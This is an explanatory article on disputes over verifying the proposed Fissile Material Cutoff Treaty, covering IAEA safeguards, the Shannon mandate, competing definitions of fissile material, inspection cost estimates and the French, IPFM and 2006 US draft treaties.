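# Verification disputes over the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty

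## What would the treaty ban, and which states are inspected now?

The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these materials, which diplomats together call fissile material. The United Nations General Assembly called for the treaty in 1993. Governments have discussed it in Geneva ever since but have not begun substantive negotiations.

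Most countries have already promised what the ban would require. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as having nuclear weapons (the "weapon states"): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All its other parties, the "non-weapon states", have renounced both the weapons and the making of material for them. The new limits would therefore apply to the five weapon states and to four nuclear-armed states outside that treaty: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. No international agreement now limits how much fissile material these nine may make for weapons. Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives that gap as the main reason interest in a cutoff treaty has lasted so long.

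### Two routes to weapon material

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. In a modern plant, a gas containing uranium spins inside very fast centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre, now slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators link thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent.

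A batch of natural uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 weighs about 140 kg. Removing uranium-238 until the uranium-235 share reaches 4 per cent leaves 25 kg of reactor fuel. Removing about 24 kg more leaves 1.1 kg of weapon material. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the waste.) A plant that makes reactor fuel has thus already removed more than four fifths of the uranium-238 that a bomb-maker would want to remove, and the same machines can remove the rest.

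The conventional line between civil and dangerous uranium is 20 per cent enrichment, above which it counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Podvig (2016), in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*, calls the line somewhat arbitrary and traces it to American officials of the 1950s, who wanted uranium that would work well in exported research reactors without being too useful in a weapon. Below about 6 per cent, uranium cannot explode because the uranium-238 captures too many neutrons. At 20 per cent an explosion is possible in theory, but a sphere of the metal inside a neutron reflector would need to weigh about 400 kg to sustain a chain reaction.

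When uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, so any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium. The plutonium can't be used while it remains in the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that, on Podvig's figures, an assembly takes about a century to decay to the level at which the rules on physical protection stop treating it as irradiated. In reprocessing, remote-controlled equipment behind heavy shielding chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. The owner can then use the plutonium in new reactor fuel or in a warhead. Fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor gives the purest weapon-grade plutonium, while the longer periods usual in power stations give "reactor-grade" plutonium, a mixture less convenient for weapons.

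The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, publishes running estimates of who makes and holds these materials. Its *Fissile material stocks* lists fourteen countries that operate enrichment plants and five (France, Russia, Japan, India and China) that operate civil reprocessing plants. Some countries make HEU for purposes other than weapons. Russia restarted a production line in 2012 to fuel breeder reactors (reactors that can produce more plutonium than they consume) and some civilian ships, and analysts believe India enriches uranium for submarine reactors.

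A ban on production *for weapons* would leave all of that legal. The ban would depend on the material's intended use, which inspectors cannot determine by measuring plutonium. They would have to establish that a plant licensed to make reactor fuel makes nothing else, and follow any newly made HEU or separated plutonium to its declared use. They would also need a way to find undeclared plants.

### Who lets inspectors in

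The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna already uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. How much of a country these safeguards cover depends on which of three kinds of agreement the country has signed.

Non-weapon states must accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on their territory. At the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had one in force, while three parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still did not. Inspections under these agreements checked what states declared, which did little to uncover what they hid. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, gives three examples from the early 1990s: Iraq was found to have run a clandestine weapons programme, South Africa announced that it had dismantled a secret one, and North Korea gave inspectors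 incomplete declarations and then refused to cooperate. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement, was introduced to address this weakness. It obliges states that adopt it to provide more information and give inspectors access to more places. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 138 of the states with comprehensive agreements had also brought a Protocol into force.

Even the strictest arrangement gives less than complete assurance. The IAEA's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) puts the number of states that received this conclusion for 2025 at 75. Evaluations were still under way for the other 63 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Iran, which is bound by a comprehensive agreement, had withdrawn so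 much cooperation that the agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared.

The five weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements. Each draws up a list of facilities, and the IAEA may choose to inspect some of them, though Podvig notes that it normally does not. The government may also take material off the list. For 2024, the IAEA found that material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way that the agreements permit. By contrast, a non-weapon state that withdrew plutonium for a weapons programme would be breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

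India, Israel and Pakistan have the third kind of agreement, called item-specific, which covers particular sites or supplies. They often signed these agreements because a foreign seller insisted. The agreements don't cover the rest of their nuclear industry, including the parts that make weapon material. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now monitors the country from outside.

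Other arrangements fill some of the gaps. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, covers France's large reprocessing and enrichment plants. Britain's only enrichment plant is no longer under Euratom's supervision, but it belongs to URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company whose founding treaty rules out production for weapons. Still, most of the world's civil plutonium is not under international inspection. Governments declared roughly 379 tonnes for the end of 2024, of which only about 146 were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

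Where comprehensive safeguards apply, inspectors aim for the *timely detection* of the diversion of a *significant quantity* of nuclear material. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, this quantity is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment. What counts as "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The agency's traditional targets are one month for separated plutonium and HEU, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

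Some critics think the quantities are too large. Analysts writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center want the values for plutonium and HEU cut by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to 1 kg. For the cutoff treaty, the bigger problem may be that the quantities are too small for states with large stockpiles. The goal makes sense for a country with no bombs, where 8 kg of plutonium could make the first. But IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, which is equal to 11,000 significant quantities.

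### The Conference and the Shannon mandate

The present effort dates from September 1993, when President Bill Clinton proposed a worldwide production ban to the General Assembly. That December the Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 L, which recommended negotiations "in the most appropriate international forum". That forum became the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body that now has 65 members. The Conference decides by consensus, and *Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2013), by the British-American nuclear policy research group BASIC, notes that this rule covers procedure as well as substance. One member can therefore prevent a negotiation from starting, which is much easier than walking out of one or rejecting its result.

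The Conference asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms on which everyone would begin negotiations. After he had consulted for more than a year, *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) announced agreement in March 1995 on a mandate of three short paragraphs, whose central wording came from the Assembly's resolution. A committee was to negotiate a ban on making fissile material for nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. The treaty had to be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable", and the committee was to report on its progress before the end of that year's session.

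Nearly every important word in this text can be read in more than one way. The ambiguity helped delegations agree on the text, but it left the hard questions for later.

The mandate calls for a "non-discriminatory" treaty, which could mean two things, and it gives no basis for choosing between them. The word could mean that all parties end up under the same inspections. BASIC reports that many non-weapon states, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, read it this way and want restrictions and verification to apply equally to states with and without nuclear weapons. Inspectors would then cover the whole civil nuclear industry of the United States or China, as they now do in Japan or Brazil. The word could also mean only that the treaty imposes the same duty on every party, even if older inequalities remain. If that duty were only to open enrichment and reprocessing plants to inspection and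 account for the material they newly produce, non-weapon states would already meet it through their existing safeguards. Weapon states would take on a new obligation, but one much lighter than those safeguards.

The phrase "effectively verifiable" does not define how effective verification must be. One possible standard is the detection of 8 kg within a month. A much looser one is whether inspectors would notice cheating large enough to alter the military balance. The phrase also left open whether effective verification is feasible. The Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* recounts that George W. Bush's administration proposed a draft treaty without verification measures in 2006, and that Barack Obama's administration reversed that position in 2009.

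No international agreement has yet defined "fissile material", as Podvig observes, and the definition would determine what counts as "production". The dispute over it is largely about how far inspections should reach. If negotiators adopted the IAEA's broad category of "special fissionable material", which includes all enriched uranium and all plutonium-239, even in spent fuel, every power reactor would be a production site and verification would cover almost the entire nuclear industry. If they chose "unirradiated direct-use material", roughly HEU and separated plutonium, production would occur only at plants that enrich uranium above 20 per cent or reprocess spent fuel. A still narrower definition, limited to weapon-grade material, would let a state keep producing slightly lower-grade material that might still work in a bomb. The United States has favoured the direct-use definition and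 Pakistan a broader one, according to BASIC.

A ban on production, taken literally, would also not stop a state from getting fissile material from an ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop the five weapon states from supplying one another, and independent estimates cited by Podvig suggest that more than half of Britain's highly enriched uranium came from the United States.

The mandate also does not specify whether "production" means past or future production, and this caused the most trouble in 1995. Some delegations told Shannon that the mandate allowed the committee to consider future production only. Others thought it extended to past production, meaning existing stocks, and still others wanted to discuss how states manage fissile material. Shannon left the dispute unresolved, and his report records an understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising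 for consideration" any of these issues.

That sentence made consensus possible, but it only allows delegations to raise existing stocks; nobody has to agree to include them. Since the Conference would also need consensus to adopt a finished treaty, a state on either side of the question could block it at the end. Governments that cared about stocks therefore had good reason to want the question settled before talks began. A similar problem arose in 1998, after Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests pushed the Conference into finally setting up the committee. According to BASIC, the effort failed because some members did not trust the process to deal with their concerns. Pakistan has since become the most persistent objector. Yet the mandate still has support. A group of government experts concluded in 2015 that Shannon's report was still the most suitable basis for negotiations, and China reaffirmed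 its support for the mandate in November 2025.

### Who has stopped, and who has not

In the meantime, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each stopped making fissile material for weapons and declared a moratorium. China has not declared one, though outside analysts generally believe it stopped production around 1990. According to BASIC, a common explanation is that China may want to keep the option of making more in case American missile defences or space weapons begin to threaten its smaller arsenal.

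The table combines the end dates given by the Arms Control Association with IPFM's picture of production at the start of 2025.

| State | Declared moratorium | HEU for military use | Plutonium for weapons | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Ended 1992 | Ended 1987 | Voluntary offer |
| Russia | Yes | Ended 1987–88 | Ended 1994 | Voluntary offer |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Ended 1963 | Ended 1989 | Voluntary offer |
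| France | Yes | Ended 1996 | Ended 1992 | Voluntary offer |
| China | No | Believed ended 1987–89 | Believed ended about 1990 | Voluntary offer |
| India | No | Continues, for naval reactors | Continues | Item-specific |
| Pakistan | No | Continues | Continues | Item-specific |
| Israel | No | Unknown | Disputed | Item-specific |
| North Korea | No | Probably continues | Probably continues | None in operation |

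The entries for the last four states rest on satellite images, reactor physics and limited official information. Podvig estimates that Pakistan's four production reactors at Khushab could produce up to 40 kg of plutonium a year, or five significant quantities, but the output of its enrichment plants is much less certain. IPFM says only that North Korea can produce both materials, while Hiroshima Prefecture, which publishes a yearly survey of disarmament, judges that production continued through 2025. Specialists disagree about Israel, and no inspector has the access needed to settle the question. IPFM repeats the usual belief that Israel makes plutonium, whereas Podvig, a member of the panel, says the reactor at Dimona now appears to run for tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of warheads.

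The four declared moratoria differ considerably in how easily a government could reverse them. The United States has shut down all its military production plants, and its one large enrichment plant belongs to URENCO, which may produce only for peaceful purposes. France has dismantled its military plants and invited foreign observers to see the work. Russia has converted part of its complex but still runs large enrichment plants that could make HEU for weapons.

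China is the hardest of the five to assess. It is building two CFR-600 breeder reactors, which the US Department of Defense expects to restore its ability to make weapon-grade plutonium. According to IPFM, the supply agreement for the reactors' Russian fuel forbids any military use of what they produce, so such use is legally barred for as long as China uses that fuel. But China has published no figures on its civil plutonium for any year after 2016, and neither the supply agreement nor its voluntary offer to the IAEA obliges it to let international inspectors track the new plutonium.

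## Should inspectors cover the whole nuclear industry or only enrichment and reprocessing?

Almost everyone who wants an inspected treaty agrees that inspectors would have to monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants, because those plants produce new HEU and separated plutonium. They disagree about whether inspectors should also cover reactors, spent fuel stores and the factories that make reactor fuel. Non-weapon states already open all of these facilities to the IAEA. Comprehensive verification would require the same of the weapon states and the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Focused verification would cover only their enrichment and reprocessing plants and the places that handle the fissile material those plants newly make.

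### Could full inspection sink the treaty?

In 1999, Lewis Dunn, then a director at the American contractor Science Applications International Corporation, argued for focused verification. Inspectors would monitor declared enrichment and reprocessing plants, including closed ones, and would follow newly produced plutonium or HEU until its owner used it for a permitted civil purpose. To find hidden plants, the treaty would rely on challenge inspections, which are visits to places where a party suspects cheating.

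Dunn's objections to comprehensive verification were mostly political. Its supporters spoke of transparency and confidence, but in Dunn's view they mainly wanted to equalise the burden of safeguards, and pursuing that aim could lose them the treaty. Some Indian officials had probably opposed the talks because they saw the cutoff as the Non-Proliferation Treaty in disguise, and inspections copied from that treaty would strengthen the suspicion. China distrusted on-site inspections, which would give it a reason not to accept a formal ban. Russia could not pay for the arms control obligations it already had. In the United States, the cost could become a major issue when the Senate debated ratification.

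These are one analyst's forecasts, and the point about Russia reflects its finances in the 1990s, but the underlying problem remains. The treaty would change very little in Japan or Brazil, so its value depends on signatures from the states that would have to open their facilities to inspectors, which gives those states most of the bargaining power. No one knows whether focused verification would persuade them to sign, because the Conference has never got as far as negotiating over it.

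There is also a technical argument for narrower inspections. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996), a study from the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, argues that a cutoff treaty would cap existing arsenals, so inspectors need not detect the loss of one significant quantity, roughly enough material for a single bomb. It adds that in many of the weapon states' existing plants, inspectors could not measure material accurately enough to detect such a loss. Cost and relevance also shaped the *French draft for a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (2015), whose official explanation limits the treaty to materials and plants that a state could actually use to evade the ban.

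### Why trust the armed states more?

Supporters of comprehensive verification see little reason to trust nuclear-armed states more than non-weapon states. Non-weapon states have all renounced the bomb, yet they do not trust one another enough to give up full inspections. A Japanese power company must account for the fuel in each of its reactors, but focused verification would let a state with thousands of warheads keep inspectors out of the same kind of reactor. Japan and the nuclear-armed state would both be promising not to turn newly made material into weapons. Checking that promise to two different standards would create two classes of party, which is hard to reconcile with a mandate for a "non-discriminatory" treaty.

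Defenders of focused verification can reply that a binding duty to open even two kinds of plant would narrow the gap left by today's voluntary offers. That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject a focused treaty outright, but it doesn't explain why the duty should cover only those two kinds.

Many non-weapon states also say that safeguards put their civil nuclear industries at a competitive disadvantage. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009), a draft treaty with commentary, lists this complaint among the reasons for wanting a verified ban.

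The strongest technical objection to focused verification is that it could miss hidden plants. Inspectors at a declared enrichment plant learn nothing directly about an undeclared one, and Podvig considers undeclared centrifuge plants virtually impossible to detect. Such a plant still needs uranium. If nobody accounts for a country's low-enriched uranium, its government could send some to a small secret plant for further enrichment. Dougherty and colleagues estimate that this plant would need to be only half as large as one that started from natural uranium. Similarly, a secret reprocessing plant needs spent fuel, which Podvig thinks would be fairly cheap and easy to monitor from the moment it leaves a reactor.

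The Brookhaven study also found an oddity in leaving spent fuel out. Inspectors would apparently have to cover spent fuel from military reactors, because a state could not exempt it as an existing stock if its plutonium had not been separated when the treaty took effect. Civil spent fuel contains plutonium too. The usual argument for exempting it is that intense radiation protects it, but that protection fades with time and is weaker from the start in fuel that has spent less time in a reactor, such as the fuel of Canadian-designed CANDU reactors.

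Podvig's own conclusion falls between the two camps. To be highly confident that nobody is secretly making HEU, inspectors would probably need measures like those in the Additional Protocol, whichever materials the treaty formally covered. Governments willing to accept less confidence could accept less intrusive inspections. But even if the treaty regulated only part of the industry, inspectors would still need some information about uranium supplies and some way to find hidden plants.

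### What each definition would leave out

Much of this argument takes the form of a dispute over how to define "fissile material", and Podvig sorts the proposals into four groups.

**Special fissionable material**, the IAEA's broad category, covers enriched uranium and plutonium-239, even in spent fuel, and uranium-233, a weapon-usable isotope made from thorium. Under this definition, inspectors would track the material until it was consumed, diluted or made practically irrecoverable. Only natural and depleted uranium and thorium would be excluded, and Podvig sees little saving in excluding them. In effect, the weapon states would accept comprehensive safeguards on everything produced after the treaty took effect.

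**Unirradiated direct-use material** is material that can be made into a nuclear weapon without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor, and that does not contain substantial amounts of fission products (the radioactive by-products in spent fuel). It includes HEU, uranium-233 and separated plutonium, except plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat for a weapon. The definition excludes low-enriched uranium and spent fuel, and therefore most of the material at ordinary power reactors.

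A treaty limited to **weapon-grade material** would cover uranium with more than 90 per cent uranium-235 and plutonium with more than 90 or 95 per cent plutonium-239. The 90 per cent threshold partly reflects what was efficient to produce. Supporters argue that a state with a modern arsenal has no reason to make lower-grade material. But the definition would exempt virtually all civil plutonium and a good deal of highly enriched uranium. It would also exempt the uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 80 per cent enriched. The United States has exploded a device made with lower-grade plutonium, and its Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that an advanced weapon state could use reactor-grade plutonium to build weapons that performed about as well as its existing ones.

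**Intermediate-grade material** is an attempt at compromise. The proposed thresholds are about 40 to 60 per cent for uranium-235 and 60 to 80 per cent for plutonium-239. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors contains about 60 per cent plutonium-239, so most of it would not be covered, nor would some of the uranium used in Russian and Indian naval reactors. The argument for the uranium threshold is that less enriched uranium would make a weapon too large. A sphere of uranium inside a reflector needs about 120 kg to sustain a chain reaction at 40 per cent enrichment and about 70 kg at 60 per cent. Podvig answers that size may matter less in the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, which contains most of the HEU in modern designs, and that some American weapons apparently used uranium of intermediate enrichment. He considers this option too similar to the weapon-grade one to justify the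 complication.

The IAEA's current categories do not include neptunium or americium, two other elements that might work in a weapon. Negotiators could add them to any of the four definitions.

### An imaginary nuclear industry

Suppose a weapon state has thirteen sites: one centrifuge plant that makes low-enriched uranium, one plant that reprocesses spent fuel from power stations, one factory that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium, and ten ordinary power reactors. The table applies Podvig's analysis to show what each definition, read strictly, would require.

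| Site | Special fissionable | Unirradiated direct-use | Intermediate-grade | Weapon-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Yes: account for all uranium | Yes: check that nothing reaches 20% | Yes: check that nothing passes the threshold | Yes: check that nothing passes 90% |
| Reprocessing plant | Yes: account for all plutonium | Yes: account for all separated plutonium | Yes: check the grade of incoming fuel | Yes: check the grade of incoming fuel |
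| Fuel factory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ten reactors | Yes | No | No | No |

Inspectors would visit the enrichment plant in every case, since machines that make reactor fuel can also make HEU. Their task at the reprocessing plant would depend on the definition. Reprocessing does not change the mixture of plutonium isotopes, so under the two grade-based definitions inspectors could simply confirm that no high-grade plutonium entered the plant. Under the direct-use definition they would have to make sure that no plutonium went missing, which is much harder. To do this well, they would also have to measure the spent fuel on arrival, although that definition formally excludes spent fuel. Podvig would therefore extend monitoring to spent fuel at both the plant and the reactors, so some of the "No" entries in the bottom row would become light checks in practice.

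The Brookhaven study lists how many inspection days each type of site needs in a year. An inspection day is one inspector's visit to a site on one day, whether for an hour or a whole shift. A large reprocessing plant needs 935, because inspectors must be there whenever it runs. A centrifuge plant needs 79, a fuel factory 80 and a power reactor only 9. Comprehensive verification of all thirteen sites in this example would thus take 1,184 inspection days a year. Dropping the fuel factory and all ten reactors would remove eleven of the thirteen sites but save only 170 days, about a seventh of the work.

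The gap shrinks further if the state recycles its plutonium. Suppose it adds a modern factory that mixes plutonium into reactor fuel, and all ten reactors burn that fuel. Even under focused verification, inspectors would follow the plutonium into the factory (390 days) and on to the reactors (19 days each). Comprehensive verification would then take 1,674 days and focused verification 1,594.

### What the inspections would cost

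Dougherty and colleagues did the same calculation for the real world, using a database of about 875 facilities in eight states: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. For each type of facility, they multiplied the IAEA's typical inspection effort in non-nuclear-weapon states by the number of facilities, then compared the effort required under three verification regimes.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
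|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | All peaceful nuclear activities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sites handling their new fissile material | All nuclear processing plants |
| What inspectors do | Inspect as in non-weapon states | Inspect those sites as in non-weapon states | Make lighter checks on production and on where the new material goes |
| Inspection days a year | 35,143 | 28,943 | 10,126 |
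| Cost a year | About $280 million | About $230 million | About $80 million |
| Extra inspectors | 850 | 710 | 240 |

In 1993, the IAEA carried out 8,200 inspection days with about 200 inspectors and a safeguards budget of about $65 million. Even the lightest option would have more than doubled that workload. The cost figures are based on about $8,000 per inspection day, which is the 1993 budget divided by the number of inspection days. The study calls this method very crude.

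As in the imaginary state, narrowing the list of sites saves little. Moving from Option 1 to Option 2 cuts the effort by 18 per cent, or about $50 million a year. Option 3 saves much more, mostly at the reprocessing plants, where the study reduces the effort from 935 days to 300. Reprocessing accounts for 60 to 74 per cent of the days in every option, while all 364 power and production reactors together account for 11 per cent of Option 1. On these figures, cost depends less on whether inspectors visit reactors than on how closely they watch reprocessing.

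Option 3 is cheaper because inspectors would do less at each plant, but the study did not assess whether they would still detect cheating. It estimated the values for Options 2 and 3 by judgement because nobody had run such regimes. Its database also lacked many small and military sites, and it described its figures for one older type of enrichment plant as somewhat arbitrary.

The three options cover only routine inspections. Three challenge inspections a year in each of the eight states, each with ten inspectors for twelve days, would add 2,880 inspector-days and $23 million to the annual total. Other arrangements could reduce the cost. Britain and France accounted for about 30 per cent of the inspection effort, and Euratom's inspectors could do much of that work while the IAEA audited them. The study also considered having the United States and Russia inspect each other. Other countries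 might not accept either arrangement, according to the study, and some might suspect Euratom of covering up for Britain and France.

The IAEA's 1995 estimate was lower, at about 25,400 inspection days and $140 million for a rigorous regime. The Brookhaven team had data on more sites, but most of the price difference came from the cost of each inspection day, which works out at about $5,600 in the IAEA's figures.

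The industry has changed since both estimates were made. The Brookhaven study assumed that 19 large reprocessing plants were operating and warned that some would close. It allotted 2,805 days to three British plants, but IPFM no longer lists Britain among the countries running civil reprocessing plants. At the study's rate of 30 days for a closed plant, those three would now need 90. Each such closure reduces the inspection effort by the same amount under both regimes, so the extra effort of covering reactors and fuel factories doesn't change.

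That extra cost is small compared with what the nuclear-armed states spend on their weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials cites an estimate that the United States spent $52.8 billion on nuclear weapons and related programmes in 2008, about a thousand times the yearly difference between Options 1 and 2. The extra cost is larger relative to the IAEA's entire safeguards budget, which was $115 million in 2007, so the strength of Dunn's warning about cost depends a good deal on who would pay.

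### What government experts agreed

The expert group that endorsed the Shannon mandate in 2015 spent eight weeks over two years on these questions. Its members came from 25 states, including the five weapon states and India, but not Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The group worked by consensus, so its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015), attributes views to "some", "many" or "a few" experts without naming them.

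The experts agreed that the treaty must ban the production of fissile material for weapons but allow it for civil purposes and for permitted military ones, such as submarine fuel. They also agreed that any definition of fissile material should center on HEU and separated plutonium, and that verification should give "credible assurance" that every party complies. They considered a treaty non-discriminatory if its obligations applied equally to all parties, and most accepted that verification methods could vary with the facilities in each state.

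Many experts wanted "production" to mean only enrichment and reprocessing. Others wanted it to start earlier in the fuel cycle and cover more plants, though not uranium mines and mills, partly for the sake of non-discrimination. When opponents objected to the cost, supporters of the broader definition answered that inspectors need not visit every listed plant equally often. This answer separates a state's duty to declare a site from the amount of inspection the site receives. Option 3 of the Brookhaven study is based on the same distinction.

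Some experts preferred to define fissile material as special fissionable material because that would give the fullest picture of a state's activities, and others preferred unirradiated direct-use material because it fits the treaty's purpose. Only a few backed the weapon-grade definition, and many thought it lacked credibility. A few wanted negotiators to set the exact isotopic threshold, close to the composition used in weapons. Some who favoured the direct-use definition conceded that the treaty might need limited checks on material outside it, much as Podvig argues.

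The experts also disagreed about what fairness requires. Some thought the cutoff treaty should correct the unequal safeguards duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others denied that any inequity exists, or argued that a treaty written to repair another treaty would itself be discriminatory.

### Three meanings of "equal"

Much of this disagreement persists because "equal" verification can refer to duties, effort or assurance.

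The experts agreed on equal obligations, meaning that every party makes the same promise and accepts checks on it. Verification focused on enrichment and reprocessing can meet that standard.

Critics of focused verification want the same treatment for the same kind of site, so that a Russian power reactor gets nine days of inspection just as a Japanese one does. Only comprehensive verification would provide that. *Equal effort* can't sensibly mean the same number of inspection days for each country. Under Option 1, with the same rules for everyone, the Brookhaven study assigned 9,592 days a year to Russia and 220 to Pakistan, because Russia had so many more plants.

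*Equal assurance* means being equally confident that each state is not cheating. It is the hardest kind of equality to achieve, and even comprehensive verification might not achieve it. Many plants in the weapon states were built before anyone expected inspections, and their operators may be unable to measure plutonium precisely enough to show that 8 kg is not missing. The same rules could therefore give less assurance about Russia than about Japan, and equal assurance would require more inspection in Russia than in Japan.

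How much assurance inspections should provide is also open to argument. Podvig explains that arms control treaties have sometimes used a different test from the IAEA's, under which verification is good enough if it reveals a violation in time for the other parties to respond before their security suffers. A weapon state with a large stockpile can therefore claim that lighter inspection would keep the world just as secure, while a non-weapon state can object that inspectors would learn less about weapon states' material than about its own. Both claims can be true while arsenals are large. As weapon states cut their stocks, small diversions would matter more, and Podvig expects the cutoff treaty's verification to become more like ordinary safeguards.

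### Two drafts compared

The panel's 2009 draft and the French 2015 draft both provide for inspections, unlike the 2006 United States draft. Both would allow civil production under inspection and require states to close or convert the plants that made material for weapons. Most non-weapon states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol would face no further requirements under either draft, but the panel's draft would require non-weapon states without the Protocol to adopt it.

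The French draft and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' draft differ most over spent fuel. The French draft defines fissile material as unirradiated material that a state could use directly in weapons. The panel's definition omits the word "unirradiated" and covers plutonium of almost any composition. Its draft's verification article requires the nuclear-armed states to accept safeguards on all civil fissile material, "including in spent fuel". In the imaginary state with thirteen sites, inspectors would visit the spent fuel at all ten reactors under the panel's draft, but would routinely visit only the enrichment and reprocessing plants under the French draft. Neither definition covers the material at the fuel factory, because the factory handles only low-enriched uranium.

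The drafts also differ in how they would find hidden plants. The panel's draft would have the nuclear-armed states accept an Additional Protocol, with limits on access to protect secrets, so that the IAEA could look for undeclared activity as it does elsewhere. Under the French draft, a party with well-founded suspicions, or the treaty's own inspectorate, could demand an explanation from the suspected state, and a challenge inspection could follow if doubts remained. This would spare states much routine intrusion, but it would work only if someone already suspected the right place, whereas the IAEA's continuing search under the panel's draft would not depend on an accusation.

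France would set up a small new organisation to run the inspections in cooperation with the IAEA, whereas the panel would give the work to the IAEA. The panel suggests covering any plant able to make a tenth of a significant quantity a year (0.8 kg of plutonium), which would bring in some laboratories, while France leaves the capacity threshold to negotiators.

Of the two, the panel's draft comes closer to equal treatment, though it does not demand it at once. During a transition, inspectors could work to somewhat less strict goals in nuclear-armed states than in non-weapon states, and the two regimes would then converge. The panel favors convergence because unequal inspections place an unequal burden on civil nuclear power, and because it aims for a world without nuclear-armed states. It accepts that full convergence would have to wait for complete nuclear disarmament.

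## Could the treaty work without international inspections?

The French draft and the panel's draft both assume that inspectors could tell whether a state was keeping its promise. Between 2004 and 2009, the United States government held that they could not and proposed a cutoff treaty without inspectors.

Earlier American governments had wanted a ban that could be verified. In June 1964, the United States told disarmament negotiators that inspections should give "a high degree of assurance" against any violation that would significantly enlarge a nuclear power's stockpile (du Preez 2005, *The Fissban*). President Clinton's 1993 proposal also envisaged a verifiable treaty. The Bush administration then reviewed the policy. On 29 July 2004, the American ambassador to the Conference, Sanders (2004), in *'[E]ffective verification of an FMCT is not achievable'*, announced that the United States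 still wanted a legally binding ban but no longer believed that anyone could realistically verify one.

Few governments followed Washington. In the General Assembly that autumn, only the United States and Palau voted against a Canadian resolution supporting the treaty, while Britain and Israel abstained. Washington's main argument was that a ban without inspections could take effect soon enough that it might still slow the growth of stockpiles. In *The Test of Effective Multilateralism*, a speech he gave as assistant secretary of state, Rademaker (2004) estimated that a verifiable treaty would take about five years to negotiate and several more to ratify.

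### The 2006 draft

In May 2006 the United States proposed the first cutoff text from any government, the *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006). It would ban new production of fissile material for weapons but leave existing stocks alone. Parties would monitor one another by "national means and methods", which in practice means their own satellites and intelligence services. A party that suspected a violation could consult the other party, request a meeting of all the parties, or go to the United Nations Security Council. The treaty would take effect once the five nuclear-weapon states had ratified it and would last fifteen years, after which the parties could extend it only by consensus. The United States also proposed a new negotiating mandate. The disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will (2006) noted that it left out the Shannon mandate's words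 "internationally and effectively verifiable".

These terms would have done little to restrain a state determined to cheat. Each of the five states whose ratification the draft required has a veto in the Security Council. Four of them had already declared they had stopped production, and the treaty could have entered into force without India or Pakistan, which had not stopped.

The draft also failed to bring the promised speed. Speakers in the Conference welcomed the initiative, according to UN Geneva (2006), and Rademaker suggested approving a text by the end of that year's session, but no negotiation began. Ford (2007), in *The United States and the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty*, blamed members who refused to start unless the Conference also took up other subjects. If their refusal was the main obstacle, giving up inspections could not remove it.

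### Why Washington gave up on inspectors

The United States' *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) considered verification effective only if it could establish with high confidence whether states were complying. The administration argued that even very extensive inspections would not meet this standard, and that they might also expose key signatories' security secrets and cost more than many countries would pay. It also argued that weaker inspections could be worse than none, because governments might trust them and stop looking for violations themselves.

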